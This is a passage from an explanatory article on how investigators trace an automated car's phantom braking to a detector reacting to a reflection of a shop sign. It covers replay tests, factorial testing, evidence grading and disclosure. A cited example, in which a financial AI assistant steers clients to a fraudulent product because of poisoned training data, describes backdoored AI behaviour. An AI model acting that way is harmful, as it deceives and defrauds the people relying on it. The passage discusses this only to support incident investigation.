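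Investigators work backwards from the braking to locate the failure. Winfield and colleagues use why-because analysis, a method by Ladkin and others that links each event to the events and conditions that caused it. Investigators check each link by asking whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. The analysis also includes things that should have happened but didn't.

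In their worked example, an elderly woman falls at home and her care robot doesn't raise the alarm. The investigators treat these as two accidents with separate causes. They find that the robot had nothing to do with the fall, but that the alarm failed in several ways, most of them partly due to a lost connection to the flat's central hub. If they had asked only whether the robot caused the fall, they would have missed what went wrong with the alarm, which was the more useful finding.

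For the wet-road stop, the reviewers can follow the braking back through the planner and the tracker to the detector. The detector made the error, but the reviewers also have to ask whether a stricter tracker should have stopped it.

The phantom lasted for 14 frames, so the reviewers calculate that the tracker could have rejected it only by waiting for a fifteenth, 1.4 seconds after the first detection. At 45 km/h, the car travels 17.5 metres in that time. A real pedestrian first detected 22 metres ahead would then have been only 4.5 metres away, and the car needs about 13 metres to stop at 6 m/s². The reviewers conclude that the tracker worked as it should and that the detector needs to be fixed.

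### Opening and testing the explanation

The two reviewers write down what they think caused the false alarm before they open the heat map. One is 80% sure it was the reflection, and the other is undecided between the reflection and the crossing. The heat map puts most of its weight on the reflection.

Before running any tests, the team lists the competing causes and the test results it would expect from each. Writing down these predictions first makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result.

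| Possible cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The reflection | Painting it out stops the alert; painting out the crossing or bollard doesn't |
| The crossing or the bollard | Painting it out stops the alert, even with the reflection visible |
| The reflection together with one of them | Removing the reflection stops the alert, and so does removing the crossing and bollard together |
| Water on the lens | A patch stays at the same place in the image while the street moves, and removing it stops the alert |
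| Wrong model version or damaged frames | The unedited frames don't reproduce the logged scores |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also list tampering as a cause, such as poisoned training data or a substituted model. They add that a model working exactly as built may have produced the harmful output without any attack. That possibility is the natural starting point for the wet-road incident, and the matching hash makes a substituted model unlikely.

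The replay supports the view that the reflection caused the pedestrian detection. Of the edits described earlier, only painting out the reflection lowers the pedestrian score below the detector's threshold. The images also show no mark that stays in the same place across frames, as water on the lens would. When the complete edited sequence is run through the tracker and planner, the tracker creates no track and the planner doesn't request braking. The explanation also passes the other validity checks, including a repeat of the edit with a different kind of fill.

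This settles the main cause in these frames, but the crossing might matter on another evening. Painting it out lowered the score by 0.05, which was too little to prevent the alert. If a fainter reflection had scored 0.53, the same drop would have taken the score below the 0.5 threshold, and there would have been no alert.

Engineers can look for such effects by varying several conditions together. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives an artificial example about the distance at which a sensor detects another vehicle. The data come from this formula, plus random noise:

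y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃

Each x is −1 at a low setting and +1 at a high one. x₁ is the other vehicle's sideways offset, x₂ is its angle, and x₃ is the speed of the car with the sensor. A fourth condition, rain, has no effect. At low speed, the two terms with x₂ cancel out, so turning the other vehicle doesn't change y. At high speed, they add up to −4x₂, so turning it from the low angle to the high one lowers y by 8.

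Engineers miss this effect if they start from the low settings and change one condition at a time. In the example, they make 100 runs this way and conclude that the angle probably doesn't matter. When they instead try all 16 combinations six times each, they find the effect in 96 runs. For the wet-road incident, the engineers could likewise test all combinations of the reflection's brightness, its distance and the presence or absence of the crossing.

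They then search the fleet's recordings for similar scenes, meaning those with an upright reflection of a lit sign in the car's lane, on wet asphalt after dark. The detector reported a lasting phantom pedestrian in six of 400 such scenes from different streets, not counting the incident, and in one of 2,000 other wet scenes after dark. If the reflections made no difference, at least six of the seven phantoms would fall among the 400 scenes only about once in 8,000 searches, so the result points to a systematic gap.

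Few companies could investigate every hard stop this thoroughly, and they don't need to. Winfield and colleagues note that airlines and hospitals conduct hundreds or thousands of internal investigations a year, many of them into near misses. These take days or weeks, while a national inquiry takes months or years. The wet-road stop, in which nobody was hurt, suits a short internal investigation of this kind.

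### What different investigators can conclude

Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that what an investigator can conclude depends above all on their access to the system. They distinguish white-box access to the model and its training data, grey-box access to logs and other data from its use, and black-box access to inputs and outputs only. In their example, a financial assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer traces this to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm that used the assistant rules out some other explanations from its logs and reaches medium confidence. The regulator can show that the behaviour was harmful but cannot identify the cause, partly because the developer has since updated the model.

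Applied to the wet-road incident, with a separate developer and ride operator, the division might look like this:

| Investigator | Available evidence | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Frames, weights, training images, internal values | The detector responded to the reflection, perhaps because its training images contained few like it |
| Operator | Logs, video and similar events from its own cars | The detector reported a pedestrian who wasn't there, and this happens more often near reflections |
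| Outside investigator | Shop footage, a site visit and whatever the companies disclose | The car braked with nobody in its way |

At companies such as Waymo, the developer is also the operator, so one party holds almost all the evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun assign low confidence to tests on a similar model when an outside investigator can't get the original. Lidar detectors differ even when trained on the same data, so a substitute may not behave as the original did.

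Access limits what investigators can find out, but it shouldn't determine the grade by itself. A developer who has only looked at a heat map has weaker evidence than an outsider who has run a replay on a sealed copy of the detector. Dehghantanha and Homayoun partly acknowledge this when they describe internal analysis techniques as indicators rather than automatic proof. A better scheme would grade each claim about a cause by the tests behind it:

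| Confidence | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Low | An explanation or a correlation points to the cause, but nobody has tested it |
| Medium | On the verified model version, removing the cause stops the failure and a control edit doesn't |
| High | The same, and people independent of the developer have repeated the test |

ISO 21448 has a useful term for the lowest grade, "potential functional insufficiency", which engineers can use when they haven't yet established that a weakness can contribute to hazardous behaviour. A cause supported only by a heat map would fit that description.

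### Secrecy, privacy and the developer's own interest

A developer has reason to prefer some explanations of an incident to others. "An unusual reflection" sounds like bad luck, while "the detector reports pedestrians at empty crossings" suggests poor training and might lead to a recall. The developer also chooses the explanation method, its settings and the frame to explain. With enough attempts, it could find a map that supports the explanation it prefers without altering any data.

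Hashes don't prevent this kind of selection. The developer could instead commit to a method and its settings before any incident, and keep every map it makes, including those it doesn't use. The outside investigator should choose which objects to paint out. As Cruise's incomplete disclosure showed, an authority that depends on a company for evidence may not learn what is missing. Winfield and colleagues describe the same dependence for care robots, where a family would have to rely on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out what went wrong.

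Trade secrecy is an obstacle, since a detector's weights may be among a company's most valuable assets. A sealed copy of the detector that accepts images and returns scores avoids much of this problem. The developer can run the copy on its own premises under supervision, and the signed hash from the car proves that the copy is the right version. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend asking for disclosure early, before updates make the original harder to reproduce, but note that no standard mechanism exists for such requests.

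The frames show faces and number plates, which are usually blurred for privacy. But blurring changes the detector's input, so the edited frames may no longer reproduce the logged scores. The investigator should keep the original frames under restricted access for replays, and use blurred copies for reports and meetings. According to IEEE Spectrum, the recorder standard IEEE 1616.1, ratified in 2023, also restricts access, using a device that locks the recorder's connector to protect privacy and prevent tampering.

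Openness can also conflict with security, because a prankster could use an explanation meant for investigators to trigger phantom braking. The public version of the wet-road finding could describe the cause but omit the exact shape and brightness most likely to trigger the braking.

Aviation protects honest reporting by keeping safety investigations separate from blame. Winfield and colleagues note that investigators of major air accidents may use the information they collect only to improve safety, not to punish people or pursue legal claims. Many companies in safety-critical industries likewise have a safety team that is independent of operations and doesn't share its evidence for use in discipline. *Maintaining a Healthy Safety Culture in Autonomous Vehicle Development and Operations* (2026) proposes using UL 4600 and its indicators to help build such a "just culture" in automated-vehicle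 companies.

This protection would probably make engineers more willing to admit that a heat map was wrong, but it is harder to defend when a company holds nearly all the evidence and an injured person needs that evidence to claim compensation. A reasonable compromise would be to protect staff statements and early hypotheses, but not the frames, the log or the model version.

### Closing the case

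The developer decides to add wet-road reflections to the detector's training images. It rejects a quicker repair, in which the car would brake for a pedestrian only if radar or lidar also detected one. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* explains that radar and lidar software can both have trouble distinguishing stationary objects from the background, so the extra condition might keep the car from braking for a real person standing still.

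The developer tests the new detector on the incident frames and on reflections that weren't in its training data. Passing on the incident frames alone would be weak evidence if the detector had trained on them. The developer also tests it on frames showing real pedestrians on wet roads, because a detector that learns to ignore upright shapes on shiny asphalt may start to ignore people.

The team then writes down what would reopen the case:

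- a phantom pedestrian at a reflection after the update
- a higher rate of missed pedestrians on wet roads
- an outside replay that gives a different result
- evidence that somebody was in the street after all

ISO 21448 gives a maximum number of incidents per hour as an example of a safety criterion, and the team could set a similar limit for phantom stops. If the team agrees on this limit before the update reaches the fleet, it is harder to dismiss later incidents as unrelated.

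It would be easy to write that the AI mistook a reflection for a pedestrian. That sentence mixes what the cameras recorded with what the engineers inferred, and gives no idea how sure they are. A better finding keeps these apart:

| Part | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Observation | "The car braked at 6 m/s² and slowed from 45 to 19 km/h. Its video and the shop's security footage show nobody in the road or near it. A passenger reported a figure at the kerb, where there is a bollard." |
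| Model output | "The detector reported a pedestrian for 14 frames, with a score of 0.81 when the tracker opened a track. The tracker and planner worked as designed." |
| Inferred cause | "The detector responded mainly to the reflection of a shop sign. When we painted the reflection out, the same model version no longer caused the car to brake. We do not know why the detector responds to such reflections." |
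| Confidence | "Medium for the cause, because nobody outside the company has repeated the replay. Medium that the weakness is systematic: we found lasting phantoms in 6 of 400 similar scenes and in 1 of 2,000 other wet scenes after dark, all from our own fleet." |
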